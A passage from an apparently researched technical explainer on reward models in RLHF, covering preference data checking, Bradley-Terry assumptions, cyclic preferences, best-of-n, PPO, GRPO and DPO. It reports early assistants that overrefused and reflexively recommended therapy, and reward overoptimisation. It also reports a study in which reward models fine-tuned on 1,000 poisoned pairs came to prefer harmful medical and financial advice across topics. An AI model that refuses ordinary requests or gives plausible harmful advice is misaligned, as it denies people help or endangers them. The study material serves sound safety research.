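The resulting models did well for their size. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen3 scored from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion. The 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 75.2, beating the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8. An 8-billion-parameter model built from Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 85.8, so the choice of starting model made almost as much difference as a thirteenfold increase in size. The Llama version also beat reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues point out that benchmark averages are an imperfect guide to how well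 a reward model will steer a generator.

In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small starting set, while about 290,000 checked pairs produced a model that beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. Many of the discarded pairs seem to have been labeled backwards. When the researchers swapped the winner and loser in discarded pairs and trained on those as well, the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

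Liu and colleagues also tested what made human checking useful. Their starting reward model scored 71.0. Judgements by people who saw only the conversation and the two replies raised the score to 71.4, notes on what a good answer to that request should contain raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure with search engines and other tools raised it to 74.2. This supports Xing's case for helping raters notice important differences.

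### What the formula assumes

Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Its most obvious assumption is that a single scale can represent everything people care about in a reply. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem giving the conditions under which preferences fit on such a scale. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert argues that people's judgements of replies satisfy essentially none of these conditions. Preferences change over time, depend on how the options are presented, and involve many qualities at once. They can also be circular, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

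The usual loss also treats each comparison as independent evidence. But a small group of workers supplied most of Bai and colleagues' data, and they often made several comparisons in one conversation. These comparisons therefore contain less information than the same number from separate people and conversations would.

The formula also assumes a fixed pattern of randomness, which forces margins to add up. If 88% of people prefer A to B and 88% prefer B to C, each margin is 2, so the margin between A and C must be 4, which means 98% prefer A to C. Bai and colleagues doubted that real preferences behave this way and expected the true margin to be smaller. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a broader family of probabilistic models, valid only under particular assumptions about the distributions.

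Pukdee and colleagues prove that the formula does fit if, for each prompt, the winning and losing replies come independently from two distributions. A developer can arrange this by using one generator for good replies and another for bad ones. The correct score is the logarithm of how many times as common a reply is among winners as among losers, so a reply three times as common among winners scores ln 3, or about 1.1. With two generators, the score measures which one probably wrote the reply, so it indicates quality only as well as the difference between the generators does.

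Training produces a set of scores even when no set fits the data exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that it finds the scores that most closely approximate people's choices, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. Two developers could therefore get different scores from the same people and the same replies if they chose different pairs to compare.

### Preferences that run in a circle

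Suppose a user asks for advice and gets a short reply, a warm reply and a detailed reply. One third of raters rank them short, warm, detailed, from best to worst. Another third rank them warm, detailed, short, and the rest detailed, short, warm. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer short to warm, warm to detailed, and detailed to short. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this kind of circle as an example of what a single reward cannot represent. No set of scores can place short above warm, warm above detailed, and detailed above short. The formula fits these preferences best when all three scores are equal, which predicts an even split for every pair.

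The circularity in this example comes from averaging over people who differ, but one person's choices can be circular too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes circular preferences to people judging different comparisons by different qualities. Someone might choose between two replies based on tone and between another two based on accuracy.

Xing gives an exact test of whether scores can reproduce people's choices. They can only if, around every loop of replies, the logarithms of the odds that people prefer each reply to the next add up to zero. In the example, the odds are 2 to 1 each time, so the total is 3 × ln 2, or about 2.08. Data can fail the test even when majority preferences do not form a loop, because the strengths of the preferences may be inconsistent.

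In the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed, the inconsistency was real but had little effect. The best set of scores lost an estimated 0.0013 bits of information per vote after allowing for chance, out of a maximum of one bit for a vote between two options. However, those scores rated whole chatbots across many kinds of prompts. Preferences among replies to a single prompt might form stronger circles that disappear when averaged across prompts.

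Several researchers have nonetheless built models that can represent circular preferences. The most direct approach gives the network both replies at once and has it pick the better one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the computation this requires grows with the square of the number of candidates. Comparing every pair among 16 replies takes 120 comparisons, whereas an ordinary reward model needs only 16 scores.

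The General Preference Model avoids this by giving each reply a vector instead of a score. With two numbers per reply, (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the simplest version replaces the margin with:

$$s(A,B) = a_1b_2 - a_2b_1$$

Swapping the replies reverses the sign of s, as it should. If the vectors for the short, warm and detailed replies point 120 degrees apart, each reply beats the next with s = 0.87, and the last beats the first with the same score. This predicts a 70% preference in each comparison.

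But now suppose a fourth reply is better than all three. In two dimensions no vector can beat the whole circle, because each direction wins only against directions on one side of it. Huang and colleagues prove that longer vectors can solve this for some circles, but that for any fixed length there are others that leave no room for an overall winner. They therefore add an ordinary score to the vectors:

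$$s(A,B) = (r_A - r_B) + v_A^{\top} W v_B$$

The scores can rank one reply above the rest, while the vectors represent cyclic preferences among the others, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The matrix W makes the vector term change sign when the two replies swap places.

Circular preferences also change the aim of training, since there may be no best reply. Some researchers treat training as a game between two generators and aim for one whose replies no rival can beat more than half the time. For the three replies above, that generator would write each kind equally often.

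Huang and colleagues report that their combined model improved results on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 1.23% with a small language model. Liu and colleagues gained more by giving raters better tools, although the benchmarks differ. For most developers, checking the labels is probably a better use of effort than replacing the formula.

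## Using the score to steer the generator

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the generator writes n replies and the user sees only the one that scores highest. The generator needs no further training, but each answer takes as much computing as n ordinary ones.

Suppose a generator can write only three replies to a prompt. It writes A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%, and their scores are 0, 1 and 3. Under best-of-n with n = 16, the user sees A only if all sixteen draws are A, which has probability $0.60^{16}$, or about 0.0003. The user sees C if at least one draw is C, which has probability $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 0.15. The user sees B the remaining 85% of the time. C is now about fifteen times as common as before, and sixteen draws can make it at most sixteen times as common. The result would be the same if C scored 1.1 or 300, because best-of-n depends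 only on the order of the scores.

The KL divergence measures how far steering has moved the generator from the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of reply y before steering, and $\pi(y)$ is its probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the generator favors replies that the reference model rarely produced. For best-of-n, researchers commonly used the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

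*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper limit. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are almost certain to all differ, as they probably would for long replies. In the three-reply example, the true value is 1.06. The paper also proves that the selected reply can outscore a single reply from the reference model at most n/(n+1) of the time. This limit is already 94% for n = 16, so drawing more replies soon adds little by this measure.

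### Trading score against drift

Developers who don't want to pay for sixteen replies to every question can train the generator to write high-scoring replies in the first place. The usual objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\text{expected score} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number β sets how heavily training penalizes the generator for moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. The penalty keeps the generator close to the kinds of replies on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the generator from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

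This objective has an exact solution. Multiply each reply's old probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, then divide by the total, Z, so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

For the three replies, the solution depends on β as follows, with best-of-16 for comparison:

| | A (score 0) | B (score 1) | C (score 3) | Average score | KL divergence |
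|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| β = 1 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.0003 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.30 | 1.06 |

The generator almost never writes C before steering, but at β = 0.5 it writes C more than half the time. C's multiplier is 4.5 at β = 2, 20 at β = 1 and 403 at β = 0.5, because halving β squares every multiplier. If C deserves its score of 3, steering has brought out an excellent reply that the generator rarely produced. But raters who judged this generator's replies would seldom have seen anything like C, so its score may be little better than a guess. If the score is wrong, the generator now repeats the same mistake in most of its replies.

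If C scores 2 points higher than B, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would choose C over B by odds of about 7.4 to 1. At β = 1, steering multiplies the generator's own odds of writing C instead of B by the same 7.4. The scores' lack of a zero point does not affect this result, because dividing by Z cancels any constant added to every score for a prompt.

Some developers have set β very low. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 for their 2022 assistant. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points of score, and they suspected it was unnecessary. Under the exact solution at that β, the generator would write C practically every time. A generator trained this way stays near its starting point mainly because its developers stop training early.

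A low β can also reduce variety more than the exact solution implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that are 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. The ideal generator would keep all its valid answers in their old proportions, but a real network usually can't match that ideal exactly. When β is small, a slightly higher share of valid answers outweighs any loss of variety. The paper therefore predicts that training will tend towards a generator that repeats a few safe answers, despite a penalty meant to prevent this.

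### Approaching the solution by trial: PPO and GRPO

A real generator can write far too many replies for anyone to compute Z, so training has to approach the solution by sampling. For years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works in rounds:

1. The generator writes replies to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished reply. The program then subtracts β times the logarithm of how much more probable the reply is now than under the reference model.
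3. Another network, the value model, predicts from the conversation and the reply so far what result the generator can expect. The actual result minus this prediction is the advantage.
4. The algorithm makes choices with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Once a probability has changed by a set fraction, PPO gives no credit for moving it further in that round.
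5. The generator writes new replies, and the process repeats.

The comparison with an expected score is essential. A reply that scores 3 should be reinforced if the generator's replies usually score 1, but not if they usually score 5. As the generator improves, the expected score rises, so replies that were once reinforced no longer are.

The value model takes a lot of memory and computation. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), it is often as large as the generator. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the value model with an average. The generator writes several replies to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each reply's score to get that reply's advantage. If four replies score 1, 2, 2 and 5, the mean is 2.5 and the advantages are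 −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 2.5. The original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 1.5, which gives −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67.

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), points out that GRPO needs one fewer copy of the language model in memory but usually many more replies per prompt. Baldo and colleagues, for example, trained their counselling chatbot on 16 replies to each of 32 prompts at every step, for 200 steps. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

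Because of that division, the better reply in a group of two always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their scores differ by 0.01 or 10. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that standard GRPO therefore settles on a different solution from the exponential one above. Its penalty also differs, acting like a KL divergence with the generator and the reference model swapped. GRPO reaches the exponential solution only if developers change both the division and the penalty. Developers often stop training long before GRPO settles, so the difference may matter less in practice.

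GRPO works with learned scores as well as with checkable answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used it to steer an openly documented chatbot with scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model built from Qwen3. It took prompts from Anthropic's published preference data but ignored the human labels, so each reward was the model's score minus a penalty for length.

### When the scores hardly vary

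Both algorithms learn from differences between results. If all 16 replies in a GRPO group score 2, every advantage is zero, and the generator learns nothing about that prompt from the scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is slow whenever a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the replies a generator is likely to write, even if it ranks every pair correctly. They measured the spread of the scores by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In their proof, the minimum time for a given improvement grows as the variance shrinks, and cutting the variance to a thousandth makes that minimum ten times longer.

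The researchers tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on the existing model's preferences, then built another that ranked replies exactly as the existing model did but gave them scores that were closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them. On the generator's own replies, the trained model with the highest score variance (0.63) ordered only 66% of pairs correctly, while the model with the closer scores ordered them all correctly with a variance of 0.11.

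The squeezed model improved the generator much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training directly on the stand-in's scores. The advantage was temporary because prolonged training on an imperfect score eventually stops improving replies and can make them worse.

Improvement after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's replies, and 0.94 with the average of the two. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one that the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally a disadvantage. In another test, with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance was also inaccurate. Its score rose the most during training, but the generator's replies did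 not improve to match.

The same test showed that the best reward model depends on the generator. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one generator's typical replies but almost identical scores to another's. Developers therefore can't choose a reward model from a leaderboard alone. They should at least score a sample of their own generator's replies and check how much the scores vary.

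*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in a recent system. Its developers used a language model as the judge, and when it scored replies one at a time, each group's scores spanned only about a quarter of the available range. They got better results by asking the judge whether each reply beat a fixed comparison reply. They also rewrote the examples used to prepare the generator to make them shorter and less formulaic. The generator's initial quality stayed the same, but it improved much faster under the same training. The report doesn't attribute this to variance, but it is another sign that the starting generator affects how much training with a reward model can improve it.

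The variance of the scores can also collapse partway through training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a case in which a generator settles on a mediocre reply and then learns slowly because its scores have stopped varying. An imperfect reward that steers the generator past that reply can make training faster, even if its scores vary less at the start.

The three-reply example suggests how a generator might get stuck. A group of 16 replies has only a 15% chance of containing C, so training the generator on most groups teaches it only to prefer B to A. The scores of its replies have a variance of 0.30 at the start. If it came to write B 98% of the time, and A and C 1% each, the variance would fall to 0.05. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best choice for it, however close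 together the scores are.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no new replies during training. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by running the exact solution backwards. If steering turns scores into probabilities, the probabilities must also reveal the scores:

$$r(y) = \beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\,\ln Z$$

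For the three replies at β = 1, the logarithms of new probability over old are −0.62, 0.38 and 2.38. These are the original scores of 0, 1 and 3 with 0.62 subtracted from each. The constant doesn't matter because the Bradley-Terry model uses only margins. DPO therefore puts these logarithms into the usual reward-model loss in place of scores:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln\,\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(\text{winner})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{winner})} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(\text{loser})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{loser})}\right)$$

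Here σ is the logistic function. Each update pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and pushes harder when the generator's implicit scores rank the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the generator's writing could become incoherent without this weighting.

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at writing summaries and single replies. Later comparisons were mixed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites one in which carefully tuned PPO won, and another in which better preference data improved results by 8% while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. It recommends DPO when the data are good and varied, and PPO when the data cover little and the developer can afford four to eight times the training cost. PPO can train on replies that appear in no preference pair, but it relies on the reward model to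 score them.

A generator trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, since its probabilities imply a score for any reply. Several teams had noticed that these implicit reward models do worse on unfamiliar replies than ordinary, explicit ones. To find out why, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss, in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* In one simple test, the preferred replies agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds learned to rank the original pairs perfectly. When the researchers reworded the replies without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly.

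Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned something that reversed the order of the reworded replies. This happens because the two kinds of model compute scores differently. An explicit model scores the hidden vector h, which largely represents what a reply means, so raising one reply's score also raises the scores of replies with similar vectors. An implicit model computes its score from the probabilities of particular tokens. Those probabilities must add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely as the first word leaves less probability for "certainly". Training can therefore lower the score of a reply that means the same as the winner but uses different words.

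The gap was smaller on a large collection of general conversations, where explicit models ordered 75% of held-out pairs correctly and implicit models 65%. Paraphrasing or translating the replies lowered these figures to 67% and 60%. But on mathematics and programming, which were out of distribution for both, implicit models did better, with 72% correct against 62%. Implicit scores are therefore less accurate than explicit ones on new wording, but not on all unfamiliar data.

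The experiments also cast doubt on a popular alternative explanation, that an implicit model's task is harder because it must learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues trained models to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit models recognised correct routes in 99% of new cases but couldn't write any.

### Steering, collecting and refitting

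Steering makes the preference data out of date, because the new generator writes replies that used to be rare. Developers can have raters compare these new replies, add the comparisons to the old ones, refit the reward model, steer the generator again, and repeat the cycle. This is slow and costly with human raters, so researchers who study the cycle often replace the raters with a larger reward model, as in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025).

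Bai and colleagues used human raters for their weekly updates in 2022, and they trained a new generator each time instead of continuing with the last one. Raters preferred the resulting assistant to one trained only on the original comparisons, but it had also been trained with about 20% more data and better settings. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained two generators with the same settings and only helpfulness data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection. The other used the same total, with about 15,000 each from the original collection, the best-of-n stage and the weekly updates. Raters clearly preferred the generator trained on the mixture.

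The result shows that comparisons between better replies can be more useful than the same number of comparisons between ordinary ones. It doesn't separate the effects of the weekly updates and best-of-n, which takes fewer resources because it needs no new generator.

Repeated steering can also narrow the data it is meant to improve, because the generator's replies become more alike and leave raters with fewer differences to judge. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by giving raters several versions of the generator at once, taken from different stages of training and rounds of updates.

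## How a score learned from narrow data judges everything else

A reward model will score replies even in kinds of conversation that its raters never saw. Random scores would order about half of all pairs correctly, but a model trained on narrow preference data can do worse. A rule that fits one goal or topic may be backwards for another, and the model then scores the worse reply higher most of the time.

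### Helpful or harmless

Bai and colleagues had separate helpfulness and harmlessness data, so they could test the effect of each kind alone. They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mixture in steps of 10% from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. Models trained on only one kind did significantly worse than chance on the other.

The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets reward opposite behavior. In the helpfulness data, the reply that does what the user asked usually wins. In the harmlessness data, where the user may be asking for help with a bank robbery, the reply that complies usually loses. A reward model trained on only one dataset cannot learn when the rule changes. Models trained on both did much better, and Bai and colleagues suggested that these models might first identify the type of conversation and then score the reply accordingly.

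Larger reward models were less sensitive to the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. In one test, the researchers made each harmlessness comparison count ten times as much in the loss. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

### Chatbots that recommended therapy

Even with both kinds of data, many early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, and they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

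Bai and colleagues traced this partly to how they collected the harmlessness data. Workers always continued the conversation from the more harmful of two replies, so the conversation got worse, and the reply that counted as better in training was only the less harmful one. After the first turn, the reward model never saw a sophisticated answer to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the assistant to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it, but their data only showed what to avoid.

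A generator could therefore get a very good harmlessness score by recognizing sensitive requests and saying that it couldn't answer, which is easier to learn than being helpful. Training had pushed too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. When the researchers separated the scores by type of prompt, the generator's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were in the ordinary range.

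The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This trained the generator more on helpfulness but did not supply the missing examples. To collect those, they planned to have workers choose the best reply to a harmful request. In an early trial, workers who were trying to provoke bad behavior sometimes got confused when they had to pick the least harmful reply, and made mistakes.

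### What survives when the goals are mixed

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied the same conflict with 54 small reward models. They took six language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and trained each on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data or both, repeating every run three times. One of their tests, XSTest, contains dangerous requests that a chatbot should refuse and safe requests that merely sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The reward models picked the right reply this often:

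| Training data | Refusing is right | Answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

A program that always preferred the refusal would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. The harmlessness-only models came close to this pattern, so their high scores on dangerous requests are poor evidence that they could recognize danger.

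They also did badly on ordinary requests. In an easy set of pairs, where one reply came from a strong chatbot and the other from a much weaker one, they preferred the strong chatbot's reply only 18% of the time, compared with 87% for the helpfulness-only models.

On some harder helpfulness tests, however, which pair a correct reply with an attractive wrong one, the harmlessness-only models did better. In one test they were right 74% of the time, compared with 23% for the helpfulness-only models. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against misleading replies. A simpler explanation is that the harmlessness-only models tend to prefer the reply that looks less helpful, which is the right choice when a test is designed to make the wrong reply look helpful. Their 18% accuracy on easy pairs supports this explanation.

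To measure what mixing loses, Tanwar and Atanasova took every case that at least one single-goal model had judged correctly and checked how many the mixed model also got right. The mixed model got 62% of them right on harmlessness tests and 57% on helpfulness tests. These figures probably overstate the loss. If two single-goal models always disagree, one of them is right about every pair, so the measure covers the whole test and equals the mixed model's ordinary accuracy. On the hard test just described, the mixed models scored 24% by this measure and 21% on ordinary accuracy. The XSTest results are easier to interpret and still show a substantial loss, especially on safe requests.

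Model size explains much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 finding that large reward models handle mixtures well. On held-out comparisons from Anthropic's data, Tanwar and Atanasova's 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 73.2% after mixed training, close to the 74.5% and 73.8% that its single-goal versions scored on their own data. A 135-million-parameter model from the same family fell from about 70% to 64%. Bai and colleagues' largest reward model was thirty times bigger than Tanwar and Atanasova's largest.

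A larger model may still have some of this problem, though. After mixed training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model still chose correctly on 98% of the XSTest requests that needed a refusal, but on only 68% of those that needed an answer. Its helpfulness-only version had chosen correctly on 96% of the requests that needed an answer. A developer who looked only at the average on held-out data would have missed this drop.

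The researchers also identified the neurons, or individual computing units, that were most active on each goal's data. Of the neurons important to at least one goal, about half were important to both, compared with 30% when neurons were selected at random. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons important to only one goal lowered accuracy by at most about one point.

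Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-goal model into the mixed one. On harmlessness tests, the two sets of activity tended to change the mixed model's accuracy in opposite directions, which suggests that the goals compete for the same neurons. Helpfulness tests showed almost no such pattern, so the evidence only partly supports this explanation.

### Is the conflict in the goals or in the data?

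Some of the conflict comes from the goals themselves. *RMB*, a 2024 benchmark of reward models, found that strong models that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank low on harmlessness. It suggested that helpfulness favors detailed answers while harmlessness favors refusals. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compared how pairs of reward models ranked outputs from a generator not trained for either model's goal. In dialogue, the helpfulness and harmlessness models systematically disagreed. For summaries, a model of overall quality and a model of faithfulness agreed about half the time, so improving one would not usually harm the other.

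Bai and colleagues got a similar result when they mixed their dialogue data with the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Large reward models trained on the mixture did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone, so combining tasks is not necessarily a problem.

Developers can make a conflict between goals worse by collecting judgements for each goal on different prompts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more technical questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers. If only experts ask technical questions, the data cannot show which answers to those questions other people would want. Similarly, in Anthropic's data, workers judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on attempts to provoke the model, so the data do not show which reply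 to a provocation is more helpful.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on an expanded version of the data, with synthetic labels for the missing judgements. They trained reward models on both goals and told each model which goal to apply. When every training example paired a goal with its usual kind of prompt, the models were accurate on new examples with the same pairing but scored just under 55% when applying a goal to the other kind of prompt. Being told the goal hardly helped, because the models had not learned to separate it from the prompts that came with it.

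Accuracy on the unusual combinations rose as the training data included more of them. It also rose when the model used one shared representation of the reply and a separate final layer for each goal. The greatest improvement came from adding a second network to predict the goal from the shared representation, and training the reward model to make that prediction difficult. But none of the designs worked well when the training data included no unusual combinations.

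The same problem can arise within a single goal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on data in which truthful replies also tended to follow instructions well. When the correlation between the two qualities was 0.6, the models were 67.8% accurate on pairs like those in training and 59.7% accurate on pairs where the qualities conflicted. The correlation is 0.63 in UltraFeedback, the widely used dataset they started from.

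Some developers score helpfulness and harm separately instead of combining them into one score. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Two scores can show that a reply is both useful and risky, which a single middling score would hide. The developer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and each model can still be wrong about prompts its own data did not cover.

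### The same goal in another dataset

A reward model trained on one "helpful" dataset may not work on another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained each reward model on one of three helpfulness datasets or one of three harmlessness datasets, then tested it on the other two with the same goal. The strong models learned from a weaker model's labels, to imitate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. According to the paper, though, about five percentage points of the shortfall on unfamiliar datasets would have remained even with the original labels. The datasets differ in their prompts, reply styles and instructions to raters, and the experiment does not show which difference mattered most.

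Le and colleagues improved the results by penalizing the reward model when its hidden vectors moved too far from those of the language model it started as. For a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised the advantage over its weak teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 1.5 points to 8.2. But a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with the same penalty did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on the Anthropic data.

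Pukdee and colleagues found a way to anticipate some of these failures. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. The size of the margins explained part of the models' accuracy, and how well the training pairs covered the kinds of replies in the test helped explain more of it. Two of the datasets focus on safety, so they were a poor match for UltraFeedback's general requests.

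### A thousand pairs of bad advice

In these examples, a reward model was applied to a new goal or a new set of prompts. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, studied what happens when developers teach a finished reward model something harmful about a single topic. Betley and colleagues (2025) had shown that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code could start behaving badly in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash looked for the same effect in two of Liu and colleagues' Skywork reward models.

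The researchers had a language model write questions asking for advice, each with a sound reply and a harmful one. In one example, a two-year-old has just had her first seizure during a fever. The sound reply says that a doctor should see her that day to rule out serious causes such as meningitis. The harmful reply sounds just as calm and knowledgeable but says that there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. The researchers kept the replies similar in length and in how much they hedged, and generated the sound and harmful replies separately so that they would not differ obviously in style. They also kept users' opinions out of the questions so that the harmful reply would not simply be agreeing with the user.

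Puri and Prakash then labeled the harmful replies as preferred and fine-tuned each reward model on 1,000 pairs, either all medical or all financial. They tested the fine-tuned models on 799 new pairs written by a different language model. These pairs covered medicine, finance and six other subjects: careers, home safety, law, relationships, sports and computer security.

Before fine-tuning, neither reward model preferred the harmful reply in any of these pairs. On the seven topics it had not trained on, the reward model built from Llama preferred the harmful reply in 86.0% of pairs after the medical training and 97.3% after the financial training. The medical version preferred harmful advice least often on relationships, at 55% of the time, and did so every time on home safety. The model built from Qwen gave similar results.

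Puri and Prakash also wrote pairs of replies to eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. These questions are not ordinary requests for advice. The table shows the results for the Llama-based reward model, including a control version that learned to prefer politer medical replies. Each margin is the sound reply's score minus the harmful reply's, so the signs are the opposite of those in Puri and Prakash's paper.

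| | Before fine-tuning | Politer medical replies | Harmful medical advice | Harmful financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers harm, all eight advice topics | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Average margin on advice | 37.1 | 3.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Prefers harm, open questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| Average margin on open questions | 31.8 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The paper gives the financial version's overall preference for harmful advice as 97.6% in one table and 95.5% in another. The percentages for the eight topics average 97.6%, so that figure is probably correct.

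The preference for harm spread much less, and unevenly, to the open questions. The financial version preferred the harmful reply 90% of the time on a question about a husband and 68% on one about making money quickly, but 3% on one about historical figures. The first two are close to requests for advice. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the fine-tuned versions lost between 6.6 and 11 points but did not reverse their preferences. They seem to have learned to prefer plausible bad advice, which is a much broader category than bad medical or financial advice but narrower than harm in general.

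### Reward models compared with language models

Puri and Prakash trained the underlying language models on the same 1,000 pairs, either by imitation of the harmful replies or by DPO, which used both replies in each pair. They then measured which reply had the higher probability per token under the language model.

| | Before training | Imitation | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical pairs | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
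| Llama, financial pairs | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen, medical pairs | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, financial pairs | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

The reward models changed far more, even though they started with no preference for harmful advice. The language models' own writing changed even less. On the open questions, the versions trained by imitation gave misaligned replies 1.2% to 8% of the time, and the DPO versions gave none in 800 attempts.

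The comparison is not entirely fair to the reward models. They are built only to choose between replies, while the probability of a reply also depends on its wording, and a language model may assign a sentence a high probability without being likely to write it. Still, the result agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that a preference learned by an explicit reward model generalizes more readily to replies with similar meanings. This is useful when the preference is right, but it can also spread a harmful error to more replies.

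### A harmless preference with a large side effect

The politeness control shows that narrow training can weaken a reward model even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Puri and Prakash trained the model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical replies, with the politer reply in each pair labeled as preferred. The average margin by which it scored sound replies above harmful ones fell from at least 31 to between 2 and 4.3 on all eight advice topics. It still scored the sound reply higher in about nine cases out of ten.

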